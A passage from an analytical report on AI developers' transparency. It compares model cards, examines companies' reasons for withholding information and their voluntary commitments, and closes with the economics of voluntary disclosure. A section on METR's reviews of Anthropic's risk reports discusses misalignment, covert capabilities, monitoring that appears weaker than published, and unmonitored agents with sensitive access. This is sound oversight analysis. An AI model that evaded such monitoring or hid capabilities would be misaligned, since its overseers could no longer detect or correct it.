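| Can outsiders repeat the capability tests? | Partly: prompts for 12 of 16 tests, no code | No | Yes | No | No |
| Names its outside risk testers? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Severe risks | Scores for biology, chemistry and cyberattacks | A section on frontier safety | Scores for seven kinds of harm, none specific to weapons or cyberattacks | Biology and cyberattack tests | Cyberattack tests and studies of how the model behaves as an agent |
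| Change history | Change log, no versioning rules | Both | Both | Both | Both |

IBM discloses far more about what went into its model, but the order is roughly reversed for severe risks. IBM's seven scores cover harms such as discrimination, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal data. It got full marks on risk because the researchers judge each company's results against its own list of risks, which means a company can gain by listing fewer. Amazon published a score of 84% for Nova Premier on a test of hazardous biological knowledge but got no point for it, because its list included fairness, which it had not measured.

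IBM isn't necessarily hiding anything. The Granite model whose costs it published is small, with 8 billion parameters, and is unlikely to be much use to someone designing a weapon. But a customer who picks the company with the highest score won't necessarily get the most information about the danger that worries them.

Amazon named the outside firms that tested Nova Premier, including Deloitte, Nemesys Insights and the evaluation group METR, and disclosed that it had paid external evaluators. It didn't disclose the terms, so readers can't tell whether those firms were free to publish a bad result.

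None of the 13 companies reported how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the answers will get an inflated score, so this omission makes every benchmark result these companies advertise harder to interpret.

### Studies of model cards

Providers can rank very differently depending on the scoring criteria. Mamirov and colleagues scored the public documentation of 50 models, giving 45% of the marks to safety tests and severe risks and only 15% to training data. Microsoft, Anthropic and xAI all received about 80%, although xAI had tied for last on the Stanford index with a score of 14.

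Part of the difference arises because xAI had released newer models by then, but most of it probably comes from the method. xAI concentrates its documentation on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risks, which count heavily in this scheme. Three language models also did the scoring by majority vote, for under $3 in total. This makes it practical to check hundreds of models, but the scores are weaker evidence than those from two researchers who read every answer and debate the difficult ones.

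Mamirov and colleagues also examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, and about 65% addressed safety evaluation, often superficially. Developers used 947 different section headings, including 97 for usage information. Someone comparing ten models would have to read all ten cards in full, since the same fact could be under almost any heading. *What's documented in AI?*, a much larger study, also found model cards uneven.

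The documents for the most advanced models have become very long. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that summarizes 28 of them from nine labs, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra document at 28,000 words. The site includes none from Amazon, Microsoft or IBM. But developers of frontier models still rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, which test qualities such as fairness, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) concludes that public transparency has declined in some respects as products have become more sophisticated.

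Compute is the clearest omission. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) found no company-reported compute figures for the leading models. Outside researchers have no estimates for nearly all of the past year's leading models, and the estimates they do have can be wrong by a factor of 30. Ritchie wants the figures because they would help show whether AI is improving through more computing power, which takes years to build, or through better methods, which could spread much faster.

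### Other companies' models on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock also rents out models from other companies, such as Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. AWS writes service cards for its own models and services, but only the developer of a hosted model can describe its training and tests. Renting the model through AWS doesn't add to what the developer has disclosed, so the quality of the documentation depends on whose model the customer picks. Writer, for example, scored 72 on the index, and Mistral scored 18.

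AWS documents the platform, including its privacy terms and automated checks for misuse. It also assigns each model a life-cycle stage, so customers can see when they may have to replace it. This information applies whichever model the customer chooses.

The disclosures don't cover the combination of a model and the platform that hosts it. A developer may have tested a model's safety with filters that Bedrock customers don't get, or without filters that they do get. A host can also store a model's weights at lower precision (quantization), which makes the model cheaper to run but can change its answers. The researchers ask companies to disclose this for each of their main distribution channels, but Amazon doesn't disclose it even for its own Nova models.

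Neither party has a full view of how people use the model. Amazon told Stanford CRFM that its own Nova developers get no usage data from Bedrock, and outside developers presumably get none either.

If the letting agency in Warsaw found a model from another company on Bedrock that handled Polish better than Nova 2 Lite, it would need that company's card for languages and test results, and AWS's pages for privacy and filters. It would then have to test the model and filters together itself. Under a sensible rule from Wan and colleagues, a company that lacks a fact can still earn some points by naming who has it. If AWS and the developers did the same in their documentation, customers would at least know whom to ask.

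### Why companies withhold information

Amazon acknowledged that it doesn't publish the information for 33 of the 100 indicators, usually without giving a reason. Anthropic answered 27 with the same sentence, saying that the information is proprietary and withheld to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google withheld information on 30 and gave specific reasons for some. IBM published most of what these companies withhold, so comparing them with IBM is a useful way to test their reasons.

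The weakest reason for withholding information is that customers don't need it. One company that declined to take part told Wan and colleagues that this type of transparency isn't appropriate for business-focused companies, but the three highest scorers all focus on businesses. IBM uses its openness as a selling point, contrasting its Granite models with others trained on pirated data. Researchers would benefit from knowing how many chips Amazon used, though a letting agency wouldn't. But the agency would find it useful to know what proportion of the training data is in Polish.

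Trade secrecy is a more serious argument for withholding training details, but some commercial companies have disclosed such details and stayed in business. Google argues that compute figures, combined with a model's size, its architecture and a summary of its data, could help competitors work out its approach. IBM disclosed all of these for its 8-billion-parameter Granite model, and put the total cost at about $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run. Writer, which like Amazon keeps its weights private, published its compute and a cost of $7–8 million.

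Still, those are cheap models, and a company that spends far more to stay at the frontier has more to lose. Google's argument is strong for detailed architecture and training methods, but much weaker for a single rounded compute figure. Because outsiders' estimates are so poor, competitors would learn something from the figure, but only how much computing Google had used, not what it had used it for. According to Ritchie, the companies already have to know these numbers for regulatory reporting. Trade secrecy also can't explain why Amazon hasn't published a whistleblower protection policy.

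Another reason Google gives for not reporting environmental impact is that the industry has no standard way to measure it. IBM and Writer published energy and water figures anyway. The index accepts estimates, so a company could report its best figure and explain how it calculated it.

Security is a good reason to withhold only some information. Google warns of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a source that a developer is likely to use. But according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), IBM has described its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, and has given external parties access to it. This doesn't prove the danger is imaginary, because attackers may be less interested in IBM's Granite models than in Google's Gemini. Still, companies apply the security argument inconsistently. Eight of the 13, including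 Google and Anthropic, describe how they protect their models from theft, which is at least as sensitive.

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* notes that developers also claim limited transparency serves safety. This claim is most convincing for tests of severe risks, because detailed questions and answers about making a pathogen could help someone make one. IBM is the only company that published the code and prompts for its risk tests, but those tests covered more ordinary harms, so they don't show whether it is safe to publish tests for severe risks. Companies can publish the scores and keep the prompts private, as Amazon did for Nova Premier. Safety is a poor reason for withholding AWS's 1,400 prompts about bias. A better reason is that developers may train on public test prompts, which would make the test results unreliable.

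Wan and colleagues think lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, though no company in the index gave that as its reason. Anthropic settled one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion, and other authors and publishers could learn from a list of sources whether they have a claim. IBM, the only company that disclosed its sources of licensed data, could do so because it was confident enough in its data to advertise it. A company with doubtful data would invite lawsuits by doing the same. Litigation is therefore a very plausible explanation for the silence, but it is a bad justification because the people kept uninformed include those whose work the company may have used without permission.

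## What have providers promised to disclose, and have they done it?

Many of the companies that keep much about their models private have promised governments that they would publish some of it. They made their main promises to the White House in 2023, at the Seoul summit in 2024, and through the G7's Hiroshima Process. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, now collects reports for the Hiroshima Process. Companies have published something under all three, but the promises are loosely worded, several important documents came late, and no government checks the accuracy of what companies publish.

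### What the companies promised

| | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | Hiroshima reporting framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | July 2023 | May 2024 | February 2025 |
| Who takes part | 16 companies, including Amazon | 20 companies, including Amazon | Any organisation that chooses to report, as Amazon has |
| What they publish | A report on each significant new model | A frontier safety framework, and how they apply it | Answers to a questionnaire about managing AI risks |
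| Deadline | None | February 2025 for the framework, none for the rest | April 2025 for the first round, with yearly updates expected |
| Who checks | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody: the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them |

Only the sixth of the eight White House commitments is mainly a promise to publish. The companies agreed to report on every significant new model they release publicly, with each report covering the model's capabilities and limitations, its suitable and unsuitable uses, the company's safety evaluations and adversarial tests, and effects on society such as bias. The other seven commitments concern matters such as red teaming, protecting model weights, watermarking, and rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and a company could keep most of them without telling the public anything.

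It isn't clear which models the promise covers. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) quotes the July 2023 version, which applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" and gave GPT-4, Claude 2 and Amazon's Titan as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the promise covers almost every large model released since, including Nova 2 Lite. If the frontier moves, the promise covers only the few models more powerful than any before them, and doesn't require Amazon to publish a report on a cheap model like Nova 2 Lite. The version for companies that joined in September 2023 instead compared each new model with the same company's best existing one.

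The Seoul commitments are more demanding on paper. Each company's frontier safety framework had to set thresholds at which risks would become intolerable, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to be open about how they did this, but each company decides when to withhold information because sharing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.

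The signatories had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. METR, the evaluation group, counted twelve published frameworks that March, so eight of the twenty signatories had missed the deadline. One of the twelve, from xAI, was a draft. xAI promised to finalize it within three months, missed that deadline in May, and published the final version in August.

The G7 countries agreed the Hiroshima code in October 2023. Companies didn't sign it individually, as they had with the White House commitments. The OECD put the code into practice with a questionnaire for companies. Some of the questions are quite specific, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats and whether it provides information about the sources of its training data. But a company can answer any of them with a sentence and a link.

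The 2023 White House commitments still stand, at least on paper. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the commitments, which the companies had said they would follow until regulations on the same issues came into force. The Trump administration now has its own accord, signed in September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a single page that asks for outside audits and for independent oversight by company boards. Five of its six signatories had also joined the 2023 commitments, but Amazon and Microsoft, which joined in 2023, didn't sign the new accord.

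The Seoul commitments have no expiry date, and AWS still cites them in the Nova 2 Lite card, so Amazon at least treats them as current. The promises that companies made at the 2026 New Delhi summit concern other subjects. Of the three, only the Hiroshima framework has an institution running it.

### How the White House signatories scored

Wang and colleagues compared the White House commitments with what the 16 signatories had published by 31 December 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The public reporting commitment, for instance, became seven indicators, including whether the company reports its model's limitations. They reviewed hundreds of the companies' own documents and ignored leaks, press coverage and outside analysis.

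Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, compared with 89% in the Stanford transparency index. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. For example, the companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams without explaining how. The researchers took this to mean that a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks, and only Google and Inflection did.

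| Points out of 30 | Score | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 83% | OpenAI |
| 24 | 80% | Anthropic |
| 23 | 77% | Google |
| 22 | 73% | Microsoft |
| 20 | 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 16 | 53% | IBM |
| 15 | 50% | Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 13 | 43% | Cohere |
| 11 | 37% | Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 4 | 13% | Apple |

The average was 53%, or 16 points out of 30. The paper's text gives Adobe 36.7%, but its averages are only correct if Adobe scored 50%. Apple signed ten months after the second group of companies, so it had much less time to publish anything.

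The ranking is very different from the Stanford index. OpenAI came first here but scored 35 out of 100 on the 2025 index, while IBM, which led the index with 95, is in the middle here. The two assessments have different dates and cover different questions. The White House never asked companies to disclose their training data or computing power, two subjects on which OpenAI earned one point out of 26 in the index. A company can therefore keep these promises fairly well and still disclose little about how it builds its models.

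Companies did worst on protecting model weights, which a thief could copy and run. The commitment's three indicators cover cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and restricting access to the employees who need it. The 16 companies averaged 17%, earning eight of 48 possible points, and 11 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two points each, and Amazon and Google got one each. Only Anthropic reported an insider-threat programme.

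Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, so the 11 companies that scored zero may protect their weights without discussing it publicly. They acknowledge that only the commitment on public reporting included a promise to publish information, and that fully describing a company's defences could help someone get past them.

They still defend the rule. The companies made their promises in public and have spoken in favour of transparency, so it is reasonable to judge them on what they disclose publicly. Using only the companies' own documents is also fairer, because each company can raise its score by publishing more. At least one company met each of the three security indicators, which suggests that the others could disclose more without endangering their model weights.

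This is a good argument for publishing more, but a zero still isn't evidence of poor security. The 17% is best understood as the share of the security promises that companies had documented. Some of the zeros are also hard to interpret, because several signatories mostly don't develop models and may have few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues cite this as a reason to write different commitments for different kinds of company.

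By contrast, the highest average, 92% for watermarking and related methods of tracing content, overstates how well companies did. Many of the 14 companies with full marks got them because they make no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%.

The scoring was also generous to companies that did one helpful thing and one harmful thing. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

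A score of zero means the most for the public reporting commitment, because a company that publishes nothing has broken that commitment. Every company reported its model's capabilities, which also helps to sell the model, and every company except Apple listed unsuitable uses. OpenAI had the highest total score but failed the indicators on limitations and suitable uses.

These scores cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September. The first group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both groups had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were closer to the commitments. They recommend that future signatories publish a report after six months on what they did about each promise, so that the public can see what they would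 not have done otherwise.

### Amazon's promises in practice

Amazon scored 20 points, which put it in the upper half of the table. At least six of the ten points it missed can be identified from the paper. Two were for security. It missed three more because it didn't show that it shared non-public safety information with the government, that its red teaming covered every risk named in the commitments, or that its trust and safety teams had enough resources or authority. The sixth was for helping citizens understand AI, a point no company received.

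Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025, in time for the Seoul deadline but too late for Wang and colleagues to count it. The framework sets a "critical capability threshold" for each of three dangers: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, and automation of AI research. Amazon promises to run tests that elicit a model's full capabilities, and to put safeguards in place before deploying any model that reaches a threshold. It also promises to publish information about these evaluations in connection with each frontier model launch, and names service cards as one place to publish it.

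Nova Premier was the first test of this promise. Amazon released the model on 30 April 2025 and published its evaluation of the three dangers about ten weeks later, in July, so customers could use the model before they could read the evidence that it was safe to release. Amazon ran automated tests itself and hired Nemesys Insights to examine CBRN risks and METR to examine the automation of AI research. It concluded that the model was below all three thresholds.

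Amazon was quicker with Nova 2 Lite, publishing the evaluation about a month after the model. But AWS hasn't added the radiological findings to the service card, where Amazon had suggested customers would find such information. Amazon has kept its promise to write a framework and applied it to both models, but it has been less reliable about telling customers the results.

Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) came out on 31 October 2025, a month before Nova 2 Lite. Amazon gives the reporting period as the fourth quarter of 2025, though only one month of that quarter had passed. Many of the answers summarize another Amazon document and refer the reader to it. Others repeat the service cards so closely that they include the sentence "In this service card, we provide an overview of our methodology."

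Reusing accurate text is fine, since a company should give the OECD and its customers the same facts, but the questionnaire covers more than the cards do. When asked whether it provides information about the sources of its training data, Amazon answered yes, "through our AWS AI Service Cards and technical documentation". A researcher who opens a card finds only the vague sentence about a variety of sources, which Amazon had already given the OECD in answer to a different question.

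The answer on security is even less useful. The question has five parts, including how often Amazon reviews its security measures and whether it has an insider-threat programme. Amazon replied to all five with one sentence about its "firm, well-tested foundation of enterprise security controls" and a reference to its framework. It did not give a yes or no on insider threats. In the sections on risk, security and transparency, Amazon also left blank the space for documents showing how it puts its policies into practice.

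The Hiroshima report has some value as an index. A regulator unfamiliar with Amazon could learn from it which documents exist, which outside firms tested Nova Premier, and that Amazon puts invisible watermarks in the output of its image, video and speech models. But a careful reader of Amazon's website would already know most of what it contains, and nobody at the OECD is responsible for checking whether answers address the questions.

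### Late and missing cards

Other providers mostly rely on model cards and system cards to keep their promise to report on new models. Neither the White House nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for these reports, so a company can publish one weeks after a model's release without clearly breaking its promise. But the delay matters because customers choose a model, and outsiders begin looking for its flaws, in those first few weeks.

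| Model | Public release | Safety document | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Model card, mid-April 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | |
| Amazon's Nova Premier | 30 April 2025 | Evaluation of severe risks, July 2025 | About 10 weeks |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Model card, 20 August 2025 | 6 weeks |
| Amazon's Nova 2 Lite | 2 December 2025 | Evaluation of severe risks, January 2026 | About a month |

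Amazon's delays differ in kind from the others because AWS published service cards for both models, and only the evaluations of severe risks came later.

Google said it had not published a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro because the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that Google had already tested the model's safety and would publish a card when the model became generally available. By then, Google had already opened it to everyone who used the free Gemini app. The White House commitment refers to public releases and has no exception for experimental ones. Such an exception would let a company delay its report for as long as it called the release experimental.

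Google published the card in mid-April, before general availability, but it was only a few pages long and didn't mention Google's frontier safety framework. A much fuller technical report followed in June. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them, and nobody has the authority under the Seoul text to settle the dispute.

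OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Its spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model "is not a frontier model", so it wouldn't get one. This explanation depends on an ambiguity in the White House text, where it is unclear whether the frontier is fixed at its July 2023 level or moves as models improve. GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4, so the commitment covers it if the frontier is fixed. If the frontier moves, OpenAI has a reasonable case, because it released a stronger model, o3, with a system card the same week.

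But a developer who builds a product on GPT-4.1 needs to know how it fails, even if a stronger model exists. The cheaper models that companies exempt on these grounds are often those businesses deploy most widely. OpenAI seems to have partly accepted this, since in May it included GPT-4.1 in a new public page of safety test results.

xAI's omission was the most serious. It released Grok 4 as its most capable model, so it couldn't argue that the model was behind the frontier, and it did so a day after an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI publicly for publishing no safety results. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. For six weeks the public had only that assurance. xAI never signed the 2023 White House commitments, but it did sign the Seoul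 ones, which also include a general promise to report on capabilities and limitations. It didn't publicly explain the delay.

These cases cover three companies over a few months, so they can't show how common late cards are. But they show that a company can choose words such as "experimental" or "frontier" after the fact, and that the pressure to publish came from journalists, campaigners and rival researchers.

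A company can also rewrite a promise that has become inconvenient. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic for dropping, in the third version of its frontier safety framework, its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it can't provide enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei may be right that a company learns which rules are workable only by trying them, but customers and regulators who relied on the old version have no say in the new one.

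### An outside check on Anthropic

A report published on time can still be wrong, and a company is badly placed to find the weak points in its own argument. Anthropic argues in its risk reports that the dangers from its models are under control, and it has let METR review several of these reports. The reviews are some of the best available evidence of what outside checking adds.

Anthropic's latest report, published in August 2026, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend, as low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that Anthropic had called the same risk very low in February. Anthropic was clearly willing to publish facts that embarrassed it. The report also disclosed that between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic hadn't run its filters against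 biological weapons on a large set of chats with contractors. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists further admissions, including an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes three claims about misalignment. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they would struggle to do serious harm in secret. The second is that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and the third is that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent many of the remaining harms. If one of these claims is wrong, the others could still prevent a disaster, provided they hold.

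In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the overall level of risk as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

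The difference matters for future models. If a model is safe because its training and safeguards work, a stronger one built the same way may also be safe, but if it is safe because it isn't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, the reassurance weakens with every new release. Someone who read only that the risk was "low" would have no reason to suspect that one explanation had much more support than the other.

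Jurkovic and colleagues also had access to examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version. These led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Whatever Anthropic's reason for the redactions, they made its safeguards look better than they were.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't look for problems that Anthropic had failed to write down. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments, none of which altered its conclusions. Still, readers learn about a veto only if the reviewer is free to mention it, so published reviews may be more favorable than those that companies block.

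METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concerns the February 2026 edition, concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR could only publish its disagreement, and neither review forced Anthropic to change its report or delay a model.

Anthropic has since announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), that it would give a METR team more access, similar to an employee's. It linked the change to its promise of stronger outside assessment and to the White House accord. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see that information and publish their reasoned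 conclusions. Anthropic also wants evaluators to hold no equity in the companies they assess.

METR published two results of this closer access on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This disagreement is significant because an early-warning threshold is useful only if the company notices when a model reaches it.

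The other was a study of how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is plausible, and Anthropic had agreed to let METR disclose whether there were redactions and whether any findings depended on them. METR used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

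However, METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Another expert might have read it differently, but only people with METR's access can check the evidence.

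## Why would a company disclose without being required to, and where does that stop?

A company may publish facts about its product because buyers will assume something worse if it doesn't. Economists showed around 1980 that, under certain conditions, this leads companies to publish everything their buyers care about, and the only law needed is one against lying. AI companies meet those conditions for some facts but not others, which helps explain why AWS publishes safe-response rates but hardly anything about its training data.

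### The unravelling argument

Suppose four companies each sell one product, and buyers would pay 25, 50, 75 and 100 for them if they knew which was which. Buyers can't tell by looking. Each seller knows what its own product is worth and can prove it for free, and nobody lies. If a seller stays silent, buyers pay the average value of all the products whose sellers stay silent.

Suppose four sellers have products worth 100, 75, 50 and 25. If they all stay silent, buyers pay the average, 62.5, for each product. The seller of the best product can get 100 by disclosing, so it does. The other three are worth 50 on average, so the seller of the 75 does better by disclosing too. The last two average 37.5, so the seller of the 50 also discloses. Buyers can then work out that the remaining product is worth 25, so its seller gains nothing by staying silent.

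Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that it works even when the seller has no competitors. His example is a box that can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller labels it "at least six", buyers should conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. They should presume that a box with no label is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller might as well tell them everything.

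Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hide any of his many pieces of evidence but can't falsify them. The result holds only if the buyer notices when something is missing.

### If disclosure costs money

Now suppose that proving a product's value costs 20. The table follows the same steps, with the best remaining product considered each time.

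| Products still silent | Price of a silent product | Best one's seller gets, if disclosure is free | Best one's seller gets, if disclosure costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 50, 75, 100 | 62.5 | 100, so it discloses | 80, so it discloses |
| 25, 50, 75 | 50 | 75, so it discloses | 55, so it discloses |
| 25, 50 | 37.5 | 50, so it discloses | 30, so it stays silent |
| 25 | 25 | 25, so it makes no difference | |

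With the cost, unravelling stops halfway. Only the top two sellers disclose, and the other two products both sell for 37.5, which is more than one is worth and less than the other is worth. The result also depends on how suspicious buyers are. If they assumed that any undisclosed product was the worst and paid only 25 for it, the seller of the product worth 50 would disclose, because that would leave 30 after the cost.

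In this example, a law that forced the last two sellers to disclose would do harm, because they would spend 40 between them and buyers would still pay a total of 75 for the two products. Dranove and Jin (2010), in their research review *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, credit the economist Boyan Jovanovic with the general result that compulsory disclosure is wasteful if cost is the only reason sellers stay silent. But the example counts only the information's effect on price. If disclosure also helped buyers avoid injury, or pushed sellers to improve, it could easily be worth 40.

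Adding a test result to a document costs an AI company almost nothing, but running the test can be expensive, and the company can lose money if the result gives competitors useful information. AWS has already computed its robustness score for Nova 2 Lite, so the cost of testing can't explain why it doesn't publish the score.

### Relaxing the other conditions

Unravelling fails completely if buyers can't check what sellers tell them. The seller whose item is worth 25 can then claim it is worth 100 as easily as anyone else, so buyers ignore all claims and pay 62.5 for everything. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone with scales can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. AWS's statement that its models "perform well" on general knowledge is like the doctor's claim. Its 95.8% safe-response rate on 1,400 prompts is more like the diamond's weight,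 but only AWS can run the test.

A seller that can't prove its product's quality can instead promise to pay if something goes wrong. Grossman shows that such warranties can substitute for disclosure. Similarly, customers whom AWS covers against copyright claims have less reason to ask what was in the training data. But an author whose book Amazon may have used gets nothing from that cover.

Buyers also have to recognise silence as a sign of lower quality. If they ignore it and pay 62.5 for any unlabelled product, the sellers of the products worth 25 and 50 will stay silent even when disclosure is free. If disclosure costs 20, the seller of the product worth 75 will stay silent too, because disclosing would leave it with only 55. Dranove and Jin suggest that something similar happens with hospitals, where patients may stubbornly believe that their own hospital is above average.

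Careful buyers can also have trouble interpreting silence, because the seller may have nothing to report. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose test is sometimes inconclusive, which lets the seller keep quiet about a bad result. Suppose there are eight products, two each worth 25, 50, 75 and 100, and sellers have tested only one of each pair. The sellers with results of 75 and 100 disclose them. The four untested products are worth 62.5 on average, and the sellers with results of 25 and 50 can hide among them by staying silent. The six undisclosed products are worth about 54 on average, so both sellers with bad results gain by hiding them, even though disclosure is free and buyers are perfectly rational. The letting agency in Warsaw has this problem with Nova 2 Lite. AWS publishes no safe-response rate for Polish, and the agency can't tell whether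 AWS got a bad result or never calculated one.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's many pieces of evidence. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones. A shrewd buyer will realise that the rest are probably worse, but won't know how much worse.

So far, buyers have wanted the information. Suppose instead that the four products differ only in how they affect other people, and that buyers would pay 60 for any of them. A seller that spends 20 on disclosure keeps only 40, so none will disclose, not even the one with the best product. Buyers' suspicion won't change that, because they don't care what the disclosure would show. The software affects the tenant with the broken boiler, for example, but the letting agency pays for it.

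Finally, disclosure can lead to lawsuits. If it brings expected legal costs of 40, even the seller of the best product would net 60, less than the 62.5 it gets when everyone is silent. Unlike money spent on testing, this money may go to people entitled to it, so Jovanovic's argument that compulsory disclosure is wasteful doesn't apply here.

### Which facts will AI companies disclose?

| | Safety test results | Training data | Severe risks |
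|---|---|---|---|
| Do customers value the information? | Yes, for ordinary failures | A little | Hardly |
| Can outsiders check it? | Partly, by running their own tests | Rarely | Mostly with special access |
| Can customers interpret silence? | Often not, since the company may not have run the test | Not reliably, since a company may be protecting trade secrets | Often not |
| What does disclosure cost? | Little, once the company has run the test | Possible lawsuits and help for competitors | Alarm about the product, and some details could help attackers |

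Safety test results come closest to meeting the conditions. A shop, for example, will pay more for a model that doesn't insult its customers. But companies choose which tests to run and which results to publish, so we should expect them to publish mainly the good ones. The Nova 2 Lite card fits this expectation because it reports three high safe-response rates, though AWS may have other reasons for leaving out the rest.

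Training data meets almost none of the conditions for voluntary disclosure. Customers have some use for information about it, but much of the value goes to authors and researchers, who don't buy the model. Unsurprisingly, most companies withhold this information, and IBM, which advertises its data as clean, is an exception.

Severe risks are the hardest case for voluntary disclosure. A letting agency won't pay more for a model that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon. Companies may also fear that disclosing such risks would alarm people about AI in general. Dranove and Jin use the same reasoning to explain why no cigarette manufacturer wanted to discuss the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful than others.

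Yet several AI companies publish evaluations of severe risks, so they must have motives that the unravelling argument leaves out. The most likely is pressure from governments, researchers and their own employees. Amazon's evaluations, for example, followed from promises it made at Seoul. The unravelling argument better explains why some business-focused AI companies disclose more, since business customers have more at stake and more reason to be suspicious of silence.

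### Salad dressing, restaurants and chemicals

The argument can be tested in other industries. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, Mathios (2000) studied salad dressings before and after nutrition labels became compulsory on most US foods in 1994, under a law passed in 1990. He combined label information with supermarket scanner sales data. Before labels were compulsory, every low-fat dressing had one and most of the fattier dressings didn't, much as the unravelling argument implies.

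But unravelling had stopped early. The unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat content, so a shopper who suspected they were all fatty couldn't tell which were the fattiest. Once the law required labels, the fattiest dressings lost a significant share of their sales. Shoppers evidently hadn't inferred everything from the missing labels, even though labels were cheap and credible.

Restaurants in Los Angeles disclosed even less. Inspectors had scored their hygiene for years, but restaurants didn't usually tell diners the results. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens, and within a month the county had voted to put the results on a standard card with a letter grade. Inspectors issued the cards throughout the county from January 1998, but each city decided whether restaurants had to display them. *The Effect of Information on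 Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) uses this difference to compare voluntary with compulsory display, based on inspection scores and tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998.

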